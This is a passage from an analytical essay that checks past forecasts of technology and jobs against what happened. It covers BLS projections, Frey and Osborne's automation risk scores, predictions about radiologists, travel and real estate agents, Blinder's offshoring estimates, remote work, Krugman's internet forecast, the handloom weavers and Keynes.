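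Predicting which occupations will grow faster than the economy as a whole is harder. BLS got this right 52% of the time for 2008–18 and 67% of the time for 2012–22, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Two other evaluations, both affected by the 2007–09 recession, found that BLS was right 58% and 57% of the time.

BLS tends to predict the direction of employment changes correctly but underestimate their size. Veneri (1997) found that its projections for 1995 had the right direction for all nine major occupational groups but were "too conservative". But according to Atalay, BLS projected in 2010 that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7% over the decade, and it fell by almost half. BLS has also expected too much automation. Stekler and Thomas cite an earlier evaluation that attributed some errors in the projections for 2000 to expected automation that never happened.

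### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, published their estimate in 2013, when both were at Oxford. Coelli and Borland (2019) break Frey and Osborne's method into four stages in *Behind the headline number*.

1. Frey and Osborne held a workshop with machine-learning experts and chose 70 occupations whose prospects they felt sure about. They read the descriptions in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks if it had enough data. They labelled 37 occupations as automatable and 33 as not.
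2. They picked nine O*NET ratings to represent three obstacles to automation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions stood for physical handling. Originality and fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social skill. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, then worked out which combinations of ratings went with each label.
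3. The classifier used the same nine ratings to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. Frey and Osborne called a probability of 0.7 or more "high risk" and added up the people who worked in those occupations in 2010. They made up 47% of US employment.

A probability of 0.9 means that an occupation's ratings closely resemble those of occupations the workshop called automatable. It doesn't mean that nine in ten of its workers will lose their jobs, or that the occupation has a 90% chance of disappearing by some date. The classifier could match the experts' opinions very well and still be wrong about automation if those opinions were wrong.

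Coelli and Borland doubt several of the 70 labels. For example, experts at the workshop labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although their listed tasks include interviewing staff and giving advice. The experts also assumed that the necessary data would be available, but gathering information is an important part of many of the jobs they labelled. Coelli and Borland suspect that people who build a technology tend to expect large effects from it. However, the AI experts in Walsh's survey thought fewer of the same 70 occupations were at risk than the workshop experts had, while the lay readers picked almost as many.

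The scores also conflict with Frey and Osborne's reasoning about dexterity, which they listed as an obstacle to automation. Atalay reports that the occupations they labelled as likely to be automated tend to require a lot of dexterity.

Other researchers got much lower figures from different methods. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* puts the range of estimates at 9% to 47% and attributes much of the difference to whether researchers rated whole occupations or single tasks. Suppose software can do most of what a typical bookkeeper does, but half of all bookkeepers also deal with clients. Rating the whole occupation puts every bookkeeper at risk, while rating each person's tasks may put only half of them at risk.

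### What the paper claimed and what people reported

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They estimated the share of employment that computers could technically replace over an unspecified number of years. Wages, regulation and new jobs would also affect what happened. But they also wrote that high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and mentioned a period of a decade or two, so readers had some reason to take the paper as a forecast.

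*Behind those headlines* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) traces most headlines about robots taking nearly half of all jobs to this one study. The study had over 4,100 citations by August 2019, and other researchers had applied its probabilities to countries from Finland to South Africa. They usually assumed that an occupation involved the same tasks everywhere, although a farm worker in a poor country may do by hand what an American does with a machine.

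Like the headlines, *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the US technology think tank ITIF, mistook the figure for a forecast of job losses, and treated it as having failed after nine years. The original paper had not predicted that loss, and its rough horizon of two decades had not passed. But ITIF also pointed out that labour productivity had grown very slowly since 2013. That is good evidence against rapid automation, because output per hour should jump if machines take over a large share of the work.

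### Testing the scores against employment

In a 2022 article for BLS, Michael Handel went through several widely cited works on automation and listed 27 occupations that they described as vulnerable to robots or AI. He then looked up what happened to those occupations between 2008 and 2018. The table shows some of them.

| Occupation | BLS projection, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
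| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Fast food workers | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| All the vulnerable occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All occupations | +10.1% | +6.6% |

The occupations thought to be doomed grew, as a group, slightly faster than employment overall. BLS's projection for the group was almost exactly right, but its projections for individual occupations had large errors in both directions. In 2008, for example, BLS projected a mild decline in telemarketer jobs, but half of them disappeared.

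AI was probably not the main cause of the steep declines. BLS researchers attributed the fall in telemarketing mostly to do-not-call registries and caller ID, and they expected fewer programmers mainly because of offshoring. The number of software engineers who wrote applications rose by 83% over the same decade, so some programmers may just have changed job titles.

Handel also showed how unusual a loss of 47% would be. Total employment would have to shrink by roughly a quarter each decade to fall that much in twenty years. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that quickly, and they had held 9% of the jobs. About 80 occupations, including typists, telephone operators and data entry keyers, lost more than 45% of their jobs over the whole period. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8% of all the jobs in 1999. This is strong evidence against the newspapers' version of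 the 47% claim, but Frey and Osborne had not predicted a fall in total employment.

A fairer test is whether occupations with high risk scores did worse than those with low ones. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made this comparison using employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. Total employment rose in every country, and it rose faster in countries that had started with more jobs at risk. The scores helped predict which occupations would grow slowly, but high-risk occupations usually did not shrink.

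Atalay's study comes closest to a direct comparison of the official projections and the risk scores, because it judges both by the same outcomes. He measured how well each predicted the change in occupations' shares of the US workforce between 2010 and 2019. BLS's projections accounted for 25.6% of the variation in growth, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities accounted for 18.5%. Using both accounted for just over a third, so Frey and Osborne's scores clearly contained information that BLS's projections lacked. The comparison slightly favours BLS, because it considers every cause of growth and decline, while Frey and Osborne considered only automation.

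Frey and Osborne's scores may simply have captured how routine each occupation's work was. Since about 2000, many economists have sorted occupations by whether they consist of routine tasks, such as filing and assembly, and whether the work is mental or manual. Coelli and Borland found that the scores did not improve on these simple categories in explaining which US occupations grew between 2013 and 2018. This is consistent with Atalay's result, because he found that the scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a measure of routine work. He compared the scores with BLS's projections and did not check what they added to the routine categories.

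*Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) found that how automated or repetitive an occupation was at the start only weakly predicted its later employment. Most changes in what Americans did at work came from changes within occupations, not from people moving between them.

*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus by Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro, tested how well several published exposure scores predicted unemployment, rather than the number of jobs. It used records from state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020. No single score predicted unemployment well, but a combination of them did. The title overstates AI's role, because few employers used much AI before 2020 and the combined scores may have picked up other differences between occupations. A model with more inputs also fits past data more easily.

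The longest test, *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026), compares predictions of mass job loss with BLS's projections, using data for 2010 to 2023. Handel found strong support for BLS's expectation of gradual change and little sign of a break with earlier trends.

### Radiologists after 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Handel quotes a similar warning, from a paper in a leading radiology journal, that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

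Hinton's remark combined career advice with a forecast of what AI would be able to do. The forecast was partly right. Handel cites many studies in which AI matched or beat radiologists at interpreting particular kinds of image. But interpreting a test set of images is only part of a radiologist's job, and the advice would have made sense only if hospitals were going to need far fewer radiologists.

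The American Medical Association counted 36,493 radiologists in 2016 whose main work was patient care, and 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all physicians who mainly treat patients fell from 4.35% to 4.26%, but it had been falling since about 2009, before AI could read scans well. BLS, which defines the occupation differently, counted 28,200 radiologists in 2024 and projected 29,000 for 2034. Because the definitions differ, the gap of about 9,000 between the 2019 and 2024 counts does not measure job losses.

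Hinton's ten years end in 2026. BLS will not publish its count for that year until 2027, but the occupation was clearly not disappearing in 2024. A doctor who finished medical school in 2016 and ignored the advice would have completed radiology training in about 2021. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

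BLS expects AI to make radiologists more efficient, but it also expects demand for healthcare to offset the effect. If a radiologist spends half the working day reading scans and AI cuts the time per scan by 40%, each patient needs 20% less of the radiologist's time. If the number of patients then grows by 25%, hospitals need as many radiologists as before, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. An ageing population and cheaper scans could both produce such growth. But if AI cut the total time per patient by 80%, the number of patients would have to grow fivefold, which is hard to imagine.

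Radiology is also a poor guide to other occupations, because the number of US radiologists depends on how many training places hospitals offer, what insurers pay for scans and when older doctors retire. Telemarketing firms can cut staff much more easily than hospitals can.

### Why occupations survive the loss of tasks

Demand can also rise because automation makes a service cheaper. Handel suggests that robo-advisers, programs that recommend investments, may partly have reached people who could never have afforded a human adviser. The number of personal financial advisers grew by 30% between 2008 and 2018. In warehouses, robots reduced the work needed for each order, but online shopping multiplied the number of orders. BLS had expected the number of labourers who move freight and stock to fall slightly, but it rose by 27.5%. Rising demand protects jobs only while it continues, so warehouse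 employment could fall if online shopping levels off and the robots keep improving.

Employers also redefine jobs when machines take over some of the tasks. The number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3% between 2008 and 2018, although robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale since 2002 and vacuuming takes up a fair amount of a cleaner's time. A household that pays for three hours of cleaning may have the cleaner spend the time saved on the kitchen rather than pay for fewer hours.

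An occupational title can also cover very different jobs. Some estimates of the threat from self-driving trucks used a category of about three million drivers. Only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers around building sites rather than the long motorway routes that suit self-driving trucks. Similarly, people expected software that reads documents to threaten lawyers, but document review took up only about 4% of lawyers' billed hours in a study Handel cites.

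None of this guarantees that an occupation will survive. Typists had employers, varied workplaces and a growing amount of text to produce, but their number still fell by 80% between 1999 and 2018. Typing was most of the job, so little was left once managers typed their own letters. An occupation is most at risk when a machine can do nearly all of its work.

### Projections after generative AI

People who expect large job losses can reply that most of these tests ended too early. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Coelli and Borland's data stop in 2018, the OECD's and Atalay's in 2019, and those of the PNAS Nexus paper in 2020. Handel's newer study includes only one full year after ChatGPT. Generative AI also weakens one of Frey and Osborne's obstacles to automation, since it can write and draw. The tests therefore show that earlier fears about robots and AI were exaggerated for the 2010s,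 but they provide little evidence about the effects of systems that can do much more.

Handel listed BLS's projections for 2019 to 2029. BLS has since published employment figures for 2024, halfway through that period, which allow an early check.

| Occupation | 2019 | Projected for 2029 | Actual in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 77,400 | 92,900 | 75,300 |
| Customer service representatives | 3,018,800 | 2,959,800 | 2,814,000 |
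| Paralegals and legal assistants | 337,800 | 373,100 | 376,200 |
| All occupations | 162.8 million | 168.8 million | 170.0 million |

The number of translators grew by half in a decade while machine translation improved, which had been one of the best arguments against the pessimists. By 2024 that growth had stopped. Customer service representatives had lost more than three times as many jobs in five years as BLS had projected they would lose in ten. But the number of paralegals, whose work also consists largely of reading and writing, had already passed the level projected for 2029, as had total employment.

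BLS's later projections may also underestimate how quickly some occupations will shrink. BLS projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall by 153,700 between 2024 and 2034. The Daily Herald reports that a separate BLS survey showed a fall of 130,180 in the year to May 2025 alone. That fall may have several causes, and the projections and the survey cover slightly different groups of workers.

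BLS still assumes that technology will change employment at about its historical pace. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* acknowledges that AI could speed up this change, but BLS analysts adjust for that only where they find convincing evidence. This policy worked well for self-driving trucks. If AI does begin to replace workers quickly, however, the projections will be wrong for several years, because the evidence will appear in employment data only after jobs have started to disappear.

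BLS's latest *Employment Projections* (2026) accordingly forecasts modest changes. It projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. Office and administrative support is the fastest-shrinking major group, with a projected loss of 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%. A year earlier, BLS had projected a 3.9% loss for the group between 2024 and 2034, so its projection for office work hardly changed after another year of AI progress. It made a larger revision to computer and mathematical occupations, cutting their projected growth from 10.1% to 7.3%.

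In August 2026, BLS also began publishing its own exposure ratings. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that analysts combine three sets of scores for what AI could do and two measures of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, then sort occupations into four categories, from low to very high. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations are in the very high category, including web developers and customer service representatives.

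BLS warns that a rating is not a forecast of job losses. The categories only rank occupations against each other, so some would be rated "very high" even if AI could do very little. They also do not distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. The three sets of scores for what AI could do are based on the abilities AI systems had by mid-2023, so they leave out most of the abilities AI agents have gained since.

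## What the internet was expected to do to jobs

The internet spread through homes and offices from the mid-1990s, so enough time has passed to check most early forecasts about it. Forecasters expected customers to bypass middlemen, which would shrink particular occupations, and employers to move office work to cheaper countries, which could reduce employment in the countries it left. They also expected employees to work from home, which would mainly change where people did their jobs.

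### Travel agents and real estate agents

Economists use the term "disintermediation" for bypassing middlemen. Travel agents and real estate agents seemed vulnerable to it because they earned commissions for matching buyers with sellers and had access to listings that customers couldn't see.

BLS expected both occupations to grow. *Occupational employment projections to 2006* (Silvestri 1997) projected 24% more travel agents by 2006, and 14% more jobs in the whole economy. The travel-booking sites Expedia and Travelocity had both opened in 1996, but Silvestri mentioned the World Wide Web as a reason to expect more jobs for computer engineers. The table compares his projections with later official counts. BLS changed its occupational categories around 2000, so the 1996 figures are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

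| Year | Travel agents | Real estate agents and brokers |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 142,000 | 360,000 |
| 2006, as projected in 1997 | 176,000 | 387,000 |
| 2006 | About 100,000 | About 560,000 |
| 2010 | 82,800 | About 470,000 |
| 2014 | 74,100 | About 420,000 |
| 2025 | 61,500 | About half a million |

BLS thus expected employment of travel agents to grow three times as fast as that of real estate agents. Instead, the number of travel agents fell by almost a third, while the number of real estate agents increased. Part of the growth in real estate came from the housing bubble. *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, BLS's own review, attributes some of its errors to the bubble. But even in 2014, well after the bubble had burst, there were more real estate agents than in 1996.

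The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has repeatedly changed its forecast for travel agent jobs. In its handbook entry for 2004, reprinted in Edinformatics' *Travel agent*, it correctly predicted a decline by 2014. In its entry for 2010, *Travel Agents*, it projected 10% growth by 2020, but the number of jobs fell by a tenth within four years. It then predicted a 12% fall by 2024, according to Travel Weekly's *Labor Department forecasts 12 percent drop in travel agent jobs by 2024*. That was about right, though the pandemic may have contributed to the fall. BLS now expects almost no change by 2035.

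Academics who studied the internet were more willing to predict that it would cut out middlemen. *Will real estate agents survive?* (Myers and Crowston, 2004) recounts that some expected it to eliminate everyone who merely matched buyers with sellers. Myers and Crowston thought a fundamental transformation of real estate was "just around the corner". They ended by forecasting that many agents in New Zealand would struggle while a smaller number used technology to serve more customers.

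Myers and Crowston also said to watch for a growing share of homes sold directly by their owners. They put brokers' share of US sales at four in five. Ten years later, Galka (2014) put it at over 90% in *What the comeback of travel agents says about real estate*, an opinion piece for a trade publication. The two figures may come from different counts, but they don't suggest that direct sales by owners were growing.

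The theory of disintermediation correctly predicted that jobs for travel agents would decline, but it wrongly predicted the same for real estate agents. One reason is that an airline seat is the same whoever sells it, and people who fly often soon learn to book their own. Houses differ in many ways, sellers know more about them than buyers do, and most people buy too few to become good at buying them.

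Airlines also had more power over the commissions they paid than any home seller did. A few large airlines sold millions of tickets and wanted to stop paying agents. They began capping commissions in 1995 and had largely abolished the standard ones by 2002, so travel agents had to charge customers directly just as websites were offering free booking.

American real estate agents also controlled the multiple listing service, a shared database of homes for sale. The seller's agent had to split the commission with any agent who brought a buyer. On a $300,000 house with a 6% commission, an even split would give each agent $9,000. The buyer paid nothing directly, so had little reason to search alone. A seller who avoided agents could save up to $18,000 but would lose access to most buyers.

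New Zealand is a rough test of how much the shared database mattered, because agents there mostly refused to share listings. Myers and Crowston thought an outside website such as Trade Me might open the market to private sellers. It did, but agents still sell most New Zealand homes. This suggests that the difficulty of selling a house protects agents even without a shared database.

The survival of real-estate brokers doesn't prove that they get sellers a better price. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Jonathan Meer found that sellers who used a broker received 5.9% to 7.7% less than those who didn't, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Real-Estate Survivors*.

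The prediction has also returned. In *Real-estate agents are going extinct just like travel agents did* (Lake, 2024), the professor Andrew Spieler argues that people no longer need either kind of agent. His prediction may prove more accurate than earlier ones because the National Association of Realtors had just agreed to a $418 million legal settlement, under which agents stopped advertising the buyer's agent's commission in the shared database. This removed part of the arrangement that had protected agents.

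### Blinder's estimates of jobs that could move abroad

In 2006 Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist, warned in *Foreign Affairs* that the internet would let employers move office work abroad, as they had long done with factory work. He guessed that 42 to 56 million US jobs, or 30% to 40% of the total, could be moved. His method was crude because he sorted whole industries rather than individual jobs. A hospital, for example, employs surgeons, who have to be there, and people who type up medical records, who could work from another country.

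Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, replaced an earlier guess with ratings of 817 occupations. He and a research assistant read the O*NET descriptions of each occupation's tasks and activities, then asked up to three questions about it.

1. Must the worker be at a particular place in the United States? If so, as with a taxi driver, the job was highly non-offshorable.
2. If not, must the worker be near colleagues or equipment? If not, as with a programmer, the job was highly offshorable.
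3. If so, must the whole workplace be in the United States? A factory can move, so most factory jobs were offshorable. An oil field can't, so its workers were non-offshorable.

They then gave occupations a score within each category, up to 100 for the easiest to move.

| Category | Score | Jobs in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 8.2 million |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | 20.7 million |
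| Non-offshorable | 26–50 | 8.8 million |
| Highly non-offshorable | 0–25 | 92.6 million |

Counting only the top two categories, Blinder estimated that 22% of US jobs could be moved abroad. He thought this too strict because communications would keep improving, so he also counted the third category and got 29%. Travel agents fell just below the stricter cutoff, and they were losing work at the time to websites rather than to workers abroad.

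Blinder acknowledged that his scores were subjective. A ranking calculated mechanically from five O*NET ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with his. He also hired a human resources professional to rate the occupations independently. Blinder says the two of them agreed roughly 80% of the time on which jobs could move at all, but the counts in his table give 73%, and chance alone would have produced about 52%.

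Blinder's ratings, like Frey and Osborne's risk scores, concerned what was possible. He said he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move, and repeated this in the 2009 journal version of the study. Critics often missed this distinction. For example, ITIF's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006) described his earlier article as predicting that one in three American jobs would probably be "shipped overseas".

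From 2002, the research firm Forrester predicted that the United States would lose about 3.4 million service jobs to offshoring by 2015. Nobody has a reliable count of such losses, so the forecast can't be checked. The predicted losses would have averaged about 260,000 a year over thirteen years, which would barely show in total employment in a workforce of over 140 million.

### Ozimek's check

Blinder's one suggestion that later data could test was that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than BLS expected. He made it because his offshorability scores had almost no correlation with BLS's projections.

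Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's offshorability scores to census data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between offshorability and job growth over the following decade. But the share of people working at home rose most in the occupations Blinder considered easiest to move abroad. Employers were apparently letting people do these jobs from elsewhere in the United States.

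Upwork, which runs the largest website for hiring freelancers, published the study. Ozimek had become its chief economist four months earlier, according to Upwork (2019). The company makes money from remote hiring and would benefit if Americans stopped seeing it as a threat. But the study's main test used Blinder's scores and public data, so other researchers could repeat it. Ozimek's further claim that American freelancers compete well against foreign ones deserves less weight because it relies on Upwork's own records.

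The lack of a relationship also doesn't mean that no jobs moved. If demand for software would have raised employment in an occupation by 30%, but employers sent a third of the new jobs to India, the occupation would still grow by 20% at home and look safe in Ozimek's data. Computer programmers, who had a score of 100, lost jobs after 2008, while software engineers gained them. BLS had expected programmers to lose jobs because of offshoring. The Cato Institute's *Offshore Miscalculations* reports a similar split between 2002 and 2005, when the country lost 68,000 programming jobs but gained 210,570 in four other computer occupations that Blinder had called offshorable.

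Evidence from outside Upwork points the same way. *Do multinational firms export jobs?* (Oldenski, 2019) found that most US companies that expand their offshoring also hire more people at home, though less educated people and those doing routine work are more likely to lose jobs or pay. Growing companies tend to hire everywhere, so this doesn't prove that offshoring created the American jobs, but it does make a loss of tens of millions of jobs very implausible.

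Blinder conceded in a 2019 *New York Times* interview, quoted in Governing (2019), that he had "missed the boat" in thinking that the huge gap in labour costs would push the work to India "rather than to South Dakota". He was still right that a great deal of office work could be done far from the office. Some jobs did go abroad, so people who read his estimate as a forecast of jobs lost were wrong mainly about how many would be lost.

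### Working from home

Forecasts of telecommuting, or working from home by phone or computer, are older than the public internet. In 1980, the futurist Alvin Toffler described an "electronic cottage" and thought society would change profoundly if 10% to 20% of the workforce moved home over the next twenty to thirty years. In 1993, the US Department of Transportation forecast 7.5 to 15 million telecommuters by 2002. According to government figures, about 3.4 million employees had a formal arrangement to be paid for work at home in 2001, less than half the low end of that forecast.

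The census asks workers how they usually get to work, and "worked at home" is one of the answers.

| Year | Share working at home |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.3% |
| 2010 | 4.3% |
| 2017 | 5.2% |
| 2019 | 5.7% |
| 2021 | 17.9% |
| 2024 | 13.3% |

These figures leave out people who work at home a day or two a week. Ozimek cites a 2019 survey in which 9.5% of workers did all their work remotely and another 26.6% did some of it, but many of them worked in places such as cafés or shared offices. The early enthusiasts could be considered right before the pandemic if every occasional remote worker is counted. The share of workers who had mostly stopped going to an office reached Toffler's 10% about a decade after his forecast period ended.

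Covid-19 caused the jump in remote work. The technology had hardly changed between 2019 and 2021, and most of the people who went home in 2020 already had a laptop and a fast connection. The adoption lag had been unusually long because managers doubted that employees would work properly out of sight, and few companies wanted to go first.

In 2019, Ozimek predicted that remote work would keep growing because younger managers were more comfortable with it. Remote work did grow, but at the average pace of 2000 to 2017, the share of people working remotely would not have reached its 2024 level until about 2090. The early forecasters predicted the change too early, and by 2019 even an optimist had no good reason to expect the increase that came within a year.

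### Krugman's 1998 predictions

The best-known bad forecast about the internet underestimated it. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, a column for the technology magazine *Red Herring*, the economist Paul Krugman (1998) predicted that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He also expected the number of jobs for information technology specialists to grow more slowly and then fall.

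His reasoning was more sensible than the quotations suggest. By his count, only about a third of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* called "very likely" had happened, and most of those were in information processing. He also noted that information technology employed no more than 3% or 4% of American workers. He concluded that people routinely expect too much of technology. That was a fair lesson to draw from the 1967 forecasts, but he applied it to information technology, the one area in which they had done well.

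The number of internet users worldwide grew roughly fivefold between 1998 and 2005. US employment in computer and mathematical occupations fell, as Krugman predicted, for only a couple of years after the dot-com crash, dropping about 5% from 2.9 million in 2000 to 2.8 million in 2002. It then rose to 3.3 million by 2008, the end of his ten-year forecast, and had passed 5 million by 2023.

Silvestri had considered much the same question seven months earlier and expected the number of computer analysts, engineers and scientists to double by 2006. The exact growth is hard to measure because the job categories changed, but he was right that these jobs would increase a lot. He also projected that the number of programmers would rise from 568,000 to 697,000, but there were about 435,000 in 2006. BLS's method of following recent trends was thus more accurate than Krugman's prediction for computer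 jobs, although it had been badly wrong about travel agents.

Twenty-five years later, Krugman admitted that he had been wrong to predict that the internet would peter out. He still defended part of his claim about its economic impact, because US productivity grew faster only from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and by a modest amount. This is a reasonable argument about living standards, but it doesn't support his forecast about jobs, because a technology can employ millions of people and eliminate half the jobs in an occupation without changing national productivity much.

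Some of the jobs the internet created were hard to foresee. In Elon University's *The 2014 Survey* (2014), the journalist John Markoff asked who would have guessed fifteen years earlier that "search engine optimization" would become a significant job category.

### What the public expected

Elon University in North Carolina also keeps an archive of more than 4,000 predictions about the internet made between 1990 and 1995. They come mostly from engineers, executives, writers and other prominent people, so they can't show what the public thought. The archive isn't a random sample of expert opinion either, because it contains only remarks that somebody wrote down and researchers later found.

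The 1996 survey of the public and economists offers a little evidence about lay people's views on offshoring. As with technology, the public put far more blame than the economists did on companies sending jobs overseas. Ten years later Blinder, a prominent economist, gave a similar warning about office work. But the 1996 answers were not forecasts, and respondents were probably thinking of factories, so their answers should not be counted as an early version of his warning, which turned out to be exaggerated.

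## Pay, working hours and the quality of work

Even when jobs are plentiful, working life can get worse if pay falls, hours get longer or the work gets duller. Two hundred years ago, British weavers, politicians and economists argued over how the power loom would affect pay and working conditions.

### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. If machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings but customers wanted only twice as many, half the stocking makers would lose their jobs. Ricardo thought capital owners would use the money that had employed these workers to hire them for other work, so wages would not fall and everyone would gain from cheaper stockings.

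Ricardo withdrew this argument in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He now wrote that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

In his new example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, enough to cover the next year's wages and leave a profit of £2,000. One year, he has half the workers build a machine instead. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after taking his £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left for wages. With the machine, he can keep making the same profit while employing fewer than half as many people.

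Ricardo did not think this had to happen. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and they would use the savings to hire workers. He also pointed out that inventions spread gradually, and he opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody in Britain. The example assumes that wages come out of a fund set aside in advance. Ricardo himself considered the case rather restrictive, according to *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015).

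Nobody knows exactly what changed Ricardo's mind after he rejected a similar argument in 1817. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the distress of handloom weavers probably influenced him, because he entered Parliament in 1819, when their protests were at their height, and sat on its committee on poor relief. This is plausible, but his chapter doesn't mention the weavers.

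### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, which created a boom in weaving at home on hand-operated looms. Weavers' average pay then fell from 240 pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. The table shows employment in the cotton industry, using figures that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory workers | Total |
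|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 427,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | 371,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | 455,000 |

In May 1823, weavers from Stockport petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage and warned that machinery threatened to leave a large population with no means of support. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP named Philips replied that wages were highest where employers used machinery. Hansard also records that when Manchester weavers complained too, Robert Peel said food was cheap enough for them to live in "comparative comfort".

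The wage figures support the weavers. Even after allowing for prices, their pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Philips compared them with machine operators, many of whom were women and children, so his comparison gave little indication of what a displaced weaver could earn.

By 1827 official opinion had moved closer to the weavers' view. That year Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, saw little hope that a revival of trade would bring back their work. It found other trades too full to take them and supported a plan to send about 1,200 families to North America for £75,000. The committee and the petitioners were right that handloom weaving was finished, although the number of weavers did not start to fall until the 1830s.

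The petitioners were less justified in blaming machinery for everything. By 1820 handloom weavers' pay had already fallen by more than half, yet factories employed only about 11,000 weavers. In 1834 the MP John Maxwell told the Commons that one person with a power loom could do the work of three handloom weavers, according to Hansard. At that rate, factories in 1820 were doing the work of about 33,000 handloom weavers, roughly a seventh of the number still working.

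Another cause was that weaving was easy to learn, so people kept entering the trade as pay fell. Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* reports that a later parliamentary committee listed five causes of the weavers' distress, including machinery, taxes, changes to the currency and exports of British yarn to foreign weavers. Power looms explain the 1830s much better. By 1833 factories employed 75,000 weavers, enough at Maxwell's rate to replace 225,000 hand weavers.

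### Why both sides could be right

Between 1820 and 1850, the cotton industry lost 200,000 handloom weavers and gained 205,000 factory workers. Predictions that machines would ruin the weavers and that cotton would employ at least as many people as before would both have been right. But the new jobs often went to different people and came with fixed hours and close supervision that many weavers hated. Mokyr and his co-authors think the problem with the factories was the quality of the work rather than the quantity.

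The long-run gains also came slowly. Acemoglu and Johnson find that average real wages across the British economy hardly rose until the 1830s. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 was in his fifties by then. Unlike his children, he probably couldn't become an engineer or a telegraph operator.

Some economists at the time recognized both the benefits and the harms of power looms. In 1834 Robert Torrens, who was also an MP, presented a petition from Bolton with 10,000 signatures. According to Hansard, he said that the looms greatly benefited society but left the weavers in distress, and that the public had a duty to help them.

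Ricardo's own prediction was less accurate. In the 1823 debate he insisted that machinery harmed the working classes generally, not the people in one particular trade. But Britain did not suffer mass unemployment, and the worst damage fell on particular trades. Stagnant wages are some evidence for his view, although rapid population growth and the after-effects of war probably also held wages down.

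Handloom cotton weaving added far fewer jobs than hand spinning had once provided, though many economists of the period believed that weaving had absorbed the hand spinners whom machines replaced, and expected the same in other trades. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that hand spinning of wool, cotton and flax employed about 700,000 people in Britain in 1770, or 8% of the population. Nearly all were women. The number of handloom cotton weavers grew by only about 130,000 between 1788 and 1820.

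Schneider compared descriptions of local employment from around 1770 with parish replies to a government survey of 1834. Of the places that appear in both, almost all had work for women around 1770, but half reported little or irregular work for them by 1834. There are no unemployment statistics for the period, and a decline in women's farm work may explain some of the change. Still, the evidence suggests that the economists underestimated the damage partly because they overlooked women who spun at home between other jobs.

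### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

By the twentieth century, some economists expected technology to leave people with too much free time. John Maynard Keynes made the best-known such forecast in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", which he wrote as lectures in 1928 and published in 1930. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He based this mainly on compound growth, since capital that grows by 2% a year increases about sevenfold in a century.

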